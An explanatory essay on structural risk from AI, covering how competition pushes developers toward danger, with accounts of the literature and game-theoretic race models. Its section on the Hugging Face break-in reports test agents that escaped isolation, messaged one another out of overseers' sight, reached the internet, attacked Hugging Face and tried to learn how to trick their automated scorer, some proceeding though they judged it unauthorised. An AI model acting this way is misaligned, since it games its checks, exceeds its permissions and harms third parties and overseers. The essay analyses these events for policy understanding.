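# Structural risk from AI: how competition and incentives lead developers to accept dangers they would rather avoid

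## What is structural risk, and where did the idea come from?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that stems from the incentives and environment shared by those who build and use AI. Companies competing for customers and investors gain from moving fast, as do states competing for military advantage. If one became more careful, its rivals would carry on, and the risk would stay much the same. The term entered discussions of AI policy in 2019, when most writers divided the dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do wrong.

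The idea bears on a puzzle that became hard to overlook in 2026: why the people who run the leading AI companies keep building a technology they warn could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, as the former US Treasury official Connor Martin explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated the case for a slower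 pace but called a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The structural reading of all this is that a person may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reasons not to go first. One can also read it as hypocrisy or salesmanship.

### The companies, and what safety costs them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and focuses mainly on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. One list of frontier developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of safety practices that covered nine companies in July. Anthropic, OpenAI,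 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are American, Mistral is French, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese.

The nine are not equally advanced. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) noted that in November 2026 those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, held the top two places on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Google was close behind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that its Gemini 4 had tied with one of Anthropic's recent models on the same index a month earlier. It also reported that in cybersecurity the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months. These gaps are short compared with the time that careful work can take. If the cybersecurity gap is a guide, a leading company that made no progress for half a year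 would be roughly level with software that is free to download.

A great deal of money depends on which AI company wins the race. Anthropic, which former leaders of OpenAI founded in 2021, had recently been valued at $965 billion when it filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, had recently been valued at $852 billion. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar said in *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (Associated Press, 2026) that the two companies were spending cash quickly to win the race and that public shareholders were the cheapest source of more.

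Safety work, by contrast, consists of the testing, safeguards, security and research that lower the chance of harm. During training, researchers try to shape how a model behaves and to see what it is doing internally. Before release, staff test whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they add safeguards where it would. Safety work also includes decisions that yield no visible product, such as holding back a finished model or abandoning a project. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a willingness to take either step as part of responsible development.

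Making AI safer can put a company at a disadvantage. The people and computers it assigns to testing aren't making the next model better, and waiting for test results delays the release. Some safeguards make the product itself worse, such as a cap on a self-driving car's speed, an example from Askell and colleagues. Other safety decisions mean turning down a sale altogether, as when a company declines to build a face-recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. Releasing late also hurts a company if there is a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from releasing a technology before rivals do. The first company can sign up customers who then find it a nuisance to switch, and it can get scarce chips, data and researchers while they are still available.

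Askell and colleagues concede that the pressure to cut corners would be weak if moving first brought little advantage, and that companies entering a market late often do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Not all safety work slows a company down, either. A model that reliably does what its user asks is a better product, so developers have commercial reasons to pay for that work. Competition threatens the safety work whose benefits don't return to the company that pays for it.

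### Externality, collective action and equilibrium

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. The buyer of such a car may pay extra to avoid the risk. Pedestrians are also at risk but aren't party to the sale, so neither the maker nor the buyer has a financial reason to consider them unless a court or regulator creates one. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on preventing such harms. A serious failure of a powerful AI system could hurt many people who never bought anything from its developer, and it could do more damage than the developer could pay for.

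An externality alone does not explain why a developer would be reluctant, since a factory owner who pollutes a river but lives upstream may be content. In a collective-action problem, each actor's best individual choice leads to an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Suppose two developers would both like three more months of testing. If both take the time, neither gains on the other. If only one does, it falls behind. Both therefore skip the testing and finish in the same order as if they had both tested, but with riskier systems.

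The developers in this example have reached an equilibrium, meaning that each is doing the best it can given what the other is doing. An equilibrium can be stable even when it is bad for everyone in it, because no one can improve matters by acting alone. Outsiders sometimes gain from this, as in a price war, where all the sellers would prefer higher prices and customers benefit because the sellers cannot agree to raise them. But a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards in response to one another, harms the public as well as the companies.

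The problem has a stricter and a looser definition. The philosopher Jon Elster, who built on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, required that each party do better by not cooperating *whatever* the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each do better by not cooperating given what it *expects* the others to do. On the looser definition, a developer may be willing to slow down if its rivals do too, and race only because it believes they will race. Reliable information about those rivals could then change its behaviour, whereas on Elster's definition it would also need a penalty or a reward.

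### What it means to reject a risk "on reflection"

Developers choose to accept these dangers, so the claim that they would rather avoid them needs explaining. Askell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn between a person's preferences about their own behaviour and their preferences about the behaviour of the whole group. The two can conflict. A fisherman may want to take a large catch tomorrow and also want a law that limits every catch, including his own.

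A developer rejects a risk on reflection if it would choose a lower level of risk when it knew the facts and could set the pace for all developers at once. Setting the pace for everyone removes the fear of falling behind, since nobody gains ground when everybody slows. The definition requires knowing the facts because companies also run risks by mistake. A developer that is overconfident about its system will spend too little on safety even if it has no competitors, and the remedy is better information about the system. Competition explains only the risk that a developer would still run after its mistakes were corrected.

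No one can observe such a preference directly, since no company has ever been able to set the pace for the rest, but companies and their staff have asked for rules that would bind everyone. In 2018 Microsoft called for regulation of face recognition, a product for which safeguards might not have paid for themselves while competitors were free to do without them. A closer match is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that it asks the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development should that ever become necessary, and that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. This is almost exactly a preference about the pace of the whole group, but it is easy to express, because a signature commits no company to anything until a government acts. Askell and colleagues believed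 that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote that, so they knew such a company from the inside but also had a reason to think well of it.

### The argument of 2019

These ideas came together in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the website Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were political scientists. Zwetsloot was finishing a doctorate at Yale, and Dafoe directed a centre for AI governance at Oxford. They did not object to the study of misuse and accidents, but argued that both kinds of study focused only on the last step of a causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. This focus, they said, leads policymakers towards remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. The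 chain is often much longer, and someone could have intervened earlier.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the idea with the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the European railways helped to cause the war and contributed to its scale. To move an army by rail, a general staff had to fit its trains into one interlocking timetable, so it could not easily send a few as a precaution without disrupting the rest. A country that waited might face a mobilised enemy while its own soldiers were still at home. Governments with largely defensive aims therefore had to choose quickly between full mobilisation and none, knowing little about each other's intentions. The trains worked as designed, and moving troops was one of their recognised uses, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes what the railways contributed. Historians still dispute how much they contributed, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe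 acknowledge, but the example only has to show that this kind of harm is possible.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche. One can ask which skier or falling branch set off the snow, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep, because on a steep enough slope something else would have set it off a little later. The underlying test is how much the danger would have fallen if a single actor had behaved differently. If a more patient engineer or a less malicious user would have made the difference, accident or misuse is a good explanation. The structural perspective is meant for cases in which the danger would have stayed about as great, which they assume are common.

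The article illustrates this assumption with examples but doesn't measure how often it holds, and it may not hold for AI. When two or three companies lead the field, a change in how one of them behaves could matter a good deal, and Anthropic's strategy depends on the belief that it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice afterwards. If so, one developer can slightly reduce the pressure on the others to accept danger. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, though, and he too regards the commercial pressure in the opposite direction as very real.

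Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide their subject into two questions. The first is how AI changes the incentives of people who may be competent and well-meaning. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. AI that sifts sensor data might allow one state to track another's missiles and submarines. The second state would then have reason to fear losing them, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to escalate before that happened. Such a war need not involve AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

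The other question is how existing incentives change the way people build and use AI. The article gives the example of Uber, whose self-driving car killed someone in 2018 after engineers under pressure to show progress had switched off its emergency brake. What follows is mainly about this second question, but the first still matters because the two effects can reinforce each other. If progress in AI makes it look as though one winner will take nearly all of a market, developers in that market have more reason to hurry, and what they release may make winning look even more valuable.

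Little of the reasoning behind structural risk was new. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists in AI policy, because those disciplines had long studied how climate change, segregation and war can come about without anyone wanting them. Schelling had shown in the 1970s that a city can become sharply segregated even if every household would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, as long as each prefers not to be heavily outnumbered. International relations scholars had explained arms races in a similar way, through the security dilemma. A state arms itself for defence, its neighbour cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack and arms in turn, and both end up less secure.

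Later writers took up different parts of the idea. Five months after the Lawfare article, Askell and colleagues used the phrase "structural risks" only for the effects of AI on society, such as unemployment and military conflict, and analysed the rivalry between developers as a collective-action problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed "unsafe development races" among the social conditions that make disasters more likely, and noted that two competing teams may divert resources from safety even when both understand the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push people into risks they would prefer to avoid, but adds that it does not always reduce safety and that its effects have to be established case by case.

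By 2025, frontier AI developers were using the category too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan for AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, lists structural risks alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI knowingly acting against its developer's intent). It defines structural risks as harms for which no single agent is at fault, and names incentives and culture as their main drivers. It sets them aside to focus on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can do much less to bring about.

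## How does structural risk differ from accidents, misuse and deliberate harm?

Most disasters have several causes, and each heading in Google DeepMind's list covers a different kind of cause, so one disaster can belong under more than one heading. A good way to tell the headings apart is to ask what change would have prevented the harm.

Suppose a criminal uses a company's new model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. If we treat this as an accident, the company trained the model to refuse such requests but the training failed, and better engineering would have prevented the deaths. If we treat it as misuse, someone should have stopped the criminal, perhaps by checking customers' identities or watching for suspicious requests. If we treat it as deliberate harm, the criminal's aim had to change. A structural explanation starts earlier, with the company's decision to release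 the model before finishing its tests because a rival was about to release one too. Different incentives for every developer would have given them all time to finish testing.

Misuse and deliberate harm are nearly the same in this example, but either can occur without the other. If a government builds its own AI system to hunt down dissidents, no supplier could refuse it, so preventing the harm would require a government with different aims. A landlord who lets an AI program reject tenants unfairly misuses it without wanting to hurt anyone.

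All four accounts could be true of the hospital. The choice between them determines whether money and laws go towards testing, policing, changing who holds power, or setting rules for the whole industry.

### The replacement test

To apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, one can imagine replacing one actor with a more careful one, without changing anyone else's situation, and ask whether the risk would fall. If it would hardly fall, something the actors share is sustaining it.

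It is often unclear whether a harm is structural, partly because the answer depends on who is treated as the actor. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake before the 2018 crash worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' cars, according to Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. If one engineer had refused, a manager might have given the job to someone else, but a more careful company might have left the brake on. The crash can therefore look structural when the engineer is treated as the actor, and like the result of an ordinary bad decision when the company is.

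Whether a risk looks structural also depends on the number of developers. Suppose three developers each run an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1% by taking more care, the total drops to about 20%. With twenty such developers, the same improvement by one lowers the total only from about 88% to about 87%. The danger looks structural in the industry of twenty. In the industry of three, one careful developer removes about a quarter of the danger, and there is no agreed threshold for how small that fraction must be for a risk to count as structural. These calculations also leave out rivals' reactions. The total falls by less if rivals speed up to overtake the careful developer, and by more if they copy its methods.

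The question can apply to a single event or to all events of that kind, and structural claims usually concern the latter. For example, a more careful skier might have prevented this afternoon's avalanche without making the slope any safer.

The test's main limit is that actors can share things other than incentives. If every developer trains its models by the same flawed method, replacing one of them with a more conscientious company that uses the same method changes little. The risk then looks structural, but it may exist because nobody knew of a better method rather than because of competition. To show that incentives contribute to the risk, we would need to know whether the same developers, with the same knowledge, would take less risk if there were no reward for being first. Nobody can run that experiment on the whole AI industry, so the evidence has to be indirect.

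### A category or a way of looking?

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who both worked on AI governance, wrote their post partly because they kept getting confused about how structural risk differed from accidents and misuse. They concluded that structure is mainly a perspective, since one can look for the incentives behind any harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would help more than other measures. They allow that someone might define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

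Their examples show how much the categories overlap. Researchers may publish a language model for the sake of their reputations, and propagandists may use it to spread false stories. The harm is misuse, but it also has a structural cause, the researchers' incentive to publish. A few cases are neither accidents nor misuse. In one, competent and well-meaning organisations hand more and more decisions to advanced AI systems because any that held back would fall behind economically or militarily, and AI gradually gains control over the future.

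In a later comment beneath the post, Clarke doubted that the label was useful, writing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of them. One could name each risk after the cause that contributes most, but it is unclear what "most" means, and Clarke thought the exercise more confusing than helpful. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment may need different safeguards, even though they interact. This is a good reason to separate the causes when analysing a disaster, but not to classify the disaster under only one of them.

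In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. Clarke and Whittlestone had advised against this kind of claim, although Krueger recommended their post as a primer. Krueger objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming and "misuse" suggests that someone wanted it. Krueger expects neither, arguing that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

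Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath Krueger's essay that the words can have the opposite effect. He argued that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers need only be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Both worries seem justified, because a structural explanation can excuse a negligent company too easily and an inquiry that blames one company can leave its competitors' incentives unchanged.

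### Where negligence fits

Much of the discussion under Krueger's essay concerned carelessness, which neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes well. Seb Farquhar took Krueger to mean that much of the danger, perhaps most, comes from events nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. Steven Byrnes wanted to use "accident" for anything an AI system does against its designers' wishes, however reckless they were. Byrnes noted that the president's commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned a lot of blame. But Byrnes agreed that accidents and misuse don't cover everything. For example, two countries might each use advanced AI to try to win a war and wipe out humanity in the crossfire, with neither side clearly a "bad actor".

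The law makes finer distinctions, and a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five categories. A person may intend a harm, or know that it will follow as a side effect. A person who knows only that it might follow is reckless, and one who did not know but should have is negligent. Harm that the person could not have been expected to foresee is an accident.

The legal scale measures what people wanted and what they knew. A structural explanation addresses why they went ahead, so both can apply to the same decision. If a developer knows its model may be dangerous but releases it to keep up with a rival, the developer is reckless on the legal scale, and competition helps explain its decision. How far that pressure excuses the developer is a separate moral question.

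A commenter on Krueger's essay suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who heard the phrase "recklessness risk" would not feel reckless, and so would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. Competition makes this mistake easier to make, since each shortcut can look reasonable to the person who takes it.

### Nearest causes, and processes that outlast people

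In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues divided catastrophic AI risks by their immediate cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause. AI races have an environmental cause, because the pressure comes from the conditions companies and armies operate in. Organisational risks, such as those from a poor safety culture, have an accidental cause. The risk from "rogue AIs", which pursue undesirable goals, has a cause internal to the AI system.

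This division does give competition its own category, but a race is seldom the most direct cause of harm. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. Anyone who recorded only the proximate cause would classify this as malicious use and miss the race that led to it. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their four sources of risk contribute to one another.

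Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, proposed the idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", which persists no matter which agents take part in it. Clarke and Whittlestone think this is essentially the point of the avalanche comparison.

Critch's idea also draws attention to effects that take time, which the replacement test can miss. Suppose a cautious chief executive takes over at a fast-moving developer and delays its next model. The risk falls at once, so the previous chief executive seems, by this test, to have been the problem. But if investors then force the new chief executive out, or customers leave for a faster competitor, the danger will be back in a year or two with different people in charge. Whether AI development works like this depends on how quickly and reliably investors and customers punish delay.

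### Structural risk and systemic risk

Scott Emmons, another reader of Krueger's essay, asked where the word "structural" came from, since the term in related work on system safety is "systemic" risk. The two terms are easy to confuse, and "systemic" has several meanings.

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a failure will spread through the whole system. If one bank defaults, the banks that lent to it lose money, depositors panic, and sound banks can fail too. The failure spreads because of how the banks are connected. Competition may explain why the first bank took excessive risks, but fraud or an earthquake could start the same chain of failures.

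The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for general-purpose AI models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", as the second *International AI Safety Report* notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report itself uses the term for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It covers two of these, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

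If a model helped one terrorist make a biological weapon, the three definitions would classify the case differently. It would fit the EU's definition of systemic risk because the harm would be large in scale. Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use. A financial regulator would call it systemic only if the damage spread from one institution to others. None of these definitions depends on why the developer released the model, which is what a structural explanation would address.

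Bengio and colleagues' review divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats the competitive pressure to put speed ahead of risk management as one of the institutional challenges that make risks hard to manage, rather than as a separate category of risk. This fits Clarke and Whittlestone's view that structure lies behind many kinds of harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

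In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack by giving tasks to thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a job by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and about 700 in the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

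Much of what happened fits the accident account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a series of failures in training and supervision. Training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had also left out protections that surround its public products. It later found that restoring the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was also not running its automated monitor of the models' written reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled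 a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of these signs.

Misuse explains little here, since no outsider used the models to attack Hugging Face and testing a model's hacking ability is a legitimate use. Whether the harm was deliberate is harder to judge. No human directed the attack, according to OpenAI, but some agents went ahead after reasoning that it was probably unauthorised, while others declined to join because they judged it unethical. People willing to attribute intentions to AI systems could call this deliberate, while others would call it a failure of training, but either way the remedy would be to train and guard the system better.

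California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, offered another explanation on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

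Bonta's explanation concerns a company's culture, which the company can change, although the focus on speed makes it sound structural. The lawsuit rests on the assumption that a more careful OpenAI would make the public safer. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harms to ChatGPT users, which the Florida Department of Legal Affairs blamed on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". In that complaint, the race is one company's culpable motive, whereas on a structural account it is a condition that all the companies face.

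OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI was in effect appealing to the replacement test, and its argument has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Replacing OpenAI with either company would not have removed the danger of such incidents, although either might have prevented this one or caught it sooner. But OpenAI also stands to gain from any explanation that spreads the blame.

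Even if every lab has the problem, competition need not be the reason, because the labs train their models in similar ways and those methods might produce cheating however fast the labs worked. OpenAI's account does not name pressure from rivals as a cause. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, but the company's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their remit, so they were in a poor position to find out why nobody had switched the monitoring on. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

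OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and the tests were running again by 8 July. The quick restart is compatible with haste, but also with a misunderstanding of the problem. The company's response after the break-in is better evidence of what a developer gives up for safety work. OpenAI paused part of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and reported significant costs and delays to its research. The pause also shows that one company can accept such setbacks without waiting for its rivals, at least once a public failure has made carrying on more damaging too.

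Showing that competition was a cause would require something like a record of staff asking to monitor these tests and managers refusing because a rival might release its model first. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the court could order the company to hand over more.

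## Why would a developer take a risk that it thinks is too high?

A company's records might show that its staff were hurrying to keep up with a rival, but not whether hurrying made sense for a company that sincerely disliked the danger. A small example with invented numbers shows how it could.

### Two developers and two speeds

Suppose two developers are building the same kind of powerful AI system. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to go fast or to be careful by doing more safety work and finishing later. The winner gets a prize worth 100. At equal speeds each developer has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if only one goes fast and 16% if both do. If there is a catastrophe, each developer loses L, whoever caused it. A developer's expected payoff is its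 chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of a catastrophe times L.

Let L be 400, so that a catastrophe is four times as bad for a developer as winning is good. If the rival is careful, a careful developer expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = 42, and a fast one expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.10 × 400 = 50, so going fast is better. If the rival goes fast, a careful developer expects 0.1 × 100 − 0.10 × 400 = −30, and a fast one expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.16 × 400 = −14, so going fast is still better. Both developers therefore go fast and expect −14 each, although each would expect 42 if both were careful.

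Both developers know that the chance of a catastrophe is 16%, and each would choose 2% if it could set the pace for both. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, but both do better if neither goes fast than if both do. This meets even Elster's strict definition of a collective-action problem. Convincing each developer that the other means well would not change either one's choice, because going fast is also the better option against a careful rival.

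A developer that expects to lose 14 by staying in the industry can lose more by leaving, because leaving does not protect it from a catastrophe that its rival causes. If the rival keeps going fast and creates a 10% risk by itself, the developer that quit expects a payoff of 0 − 0.10 × 400 = −40.

The claim that quitting is pointless is weaker than it looks, because a rival with nobody left to beat has no reason to hurry. The rival would win either way, so it would expect 100 − 40 = 60 by going fast and 100 − 8 = 92 by being careful, if being careful cut its risk to 2%. If it did slow down, the developer that quit would expect −8, which is better than −14. Quitting is pointless only if the rival still faces pressure from another competitor, which is likely in a field of nine companies.

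### Two forces that multiply

When one developer goes fast against a careful rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% and the rival's falls from 50% to 10%, so the pair gains nothing overall. The chance of a catastrophe also rises by 8 percentage points, an expected loss of 32 for each developer. The fast developer goes ahead because its own gain of 40 exceeds its own loss of 32. It would hold back if it also had to count its rival's loss of 32 from the added risk. Its decision thus depends both on competition for the prize and on an externality, the added risk to its rival.

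The economist Li Gan tried to measure these two forces separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan modelled three companies that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%.

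If the prize went to one of the three companies at random, so that speed didn't help anyone win it, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If the companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it added, instead of a third of it, the chance would be 33%. Neither competing for the prize nor undercounting the danger is enough by itself to make the companies race at the original speed, because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

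Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the three companies would race at that speed. The percentages are therefore illustrative and provide little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Even the share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first. It is 91% when the contest is removed first and 39% when the externality is. The multiplication is a more robust result because it follows from the structure of the model.

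Gan also found that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Likewise, in the two-developer example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 16% to 10% if one fast developer becomes careful, and to 2% if both do. The developer that slows down alone also does worse, falling from −14 to −30, while its rival rises from −14 to 50.

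### When caution depends on trust

The game changes as the loss, L, gets larger. The table shows one developer's expected payoff for three values of L. Each entry lists the value of the developer's chance of winning, then its expected loss from a catastrophe.

| Loss | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 400 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 50 − 64 = −14 | Both go fast |
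| L = 600 | 50 − 12 = 38 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 50 − 96 = −46 | Both careful or both fast |
| L = 700 | 50 − 14 = 36 | 90 − 70 = 20 | 10 − 70 = −60 | 50 − 112 = −62 | Both careful |

With L = 600, a developer prefers to be careful if its rival is careful (38 against 30) and to go fast if its rival goes fast (−46 against −50), so there is one equilibrium where both are careful and another where both go fast. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but will go after a rabbit if he suspects the other will. With L = 700, being careful is best whatever the rival does, so the race ends even if the developers don't trust each other.

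Two break-even values of L separate these cases. Going fast always raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, which is worth 40. Against a careful rival, it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 8 points, so going fast is the better choice if 0.08 × L is less than 40, or L is below 500. Against a fast rival, it adds only 6 points, because the rival's speed already creates much of the danger, so going fast is the better choice until L reaches about 667. Between 500 and 667, each developer's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

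How much trust they need varies within that range. At L = 600, a developer does 8 better by being careful than by being fast if its rival is careful, and 4 worse if its rival is fast. It should therefore be careful if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of being careful. At L = 520, it does only 1.6 better or 8.8 worse, so it would need to be about 85% sure. Two developers who both dread a catastrophe might still race because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

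Some remarks by company leaders suggest that developers are in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, infer that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. But the remarks are also compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would welcome a pause by everyone and then gain by breaking it. Distinguishing the two games would require knowing what Google DeepMind would do if its rivals had paused and nobody was checking.

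People often cite the prisoner's dilemma as proof that no agreement could last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this with a simpler game. If neither side builds superhuman AI, nothing happens. If one does, it either wins the race or loses control of its AI, and losing control is a disaster for both. For a side that thinks the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building alone is a good bet only when the chance of losing control is below 10%. Above that, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers not to build as long as the other doesn't.

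By the same arithmetic, a person who puts the chance of disaster at 25% is in a stag hunt if the disaster is more than three times as bad as winning is good. Amodei has given that figure, but for the chance of things going very badly in general, not only through a loss of control. So if company leaders mean what they say about the danger, they lack assurance that their rivals would hold back too, and an agreement would need good verification more than heavy penalties.

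In all these games the players choose only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, the firms hold back. These are the same three regimes as at L = 400, 600 and 700, although here the hazard varies while the size of the loss stays fixed. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the players choosing only once.

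A developer may also keep racing because it doubts that its rival will stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms keep going until disaster strikes, even when each would have stopped if the other had.

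### When even winning is a bad bet

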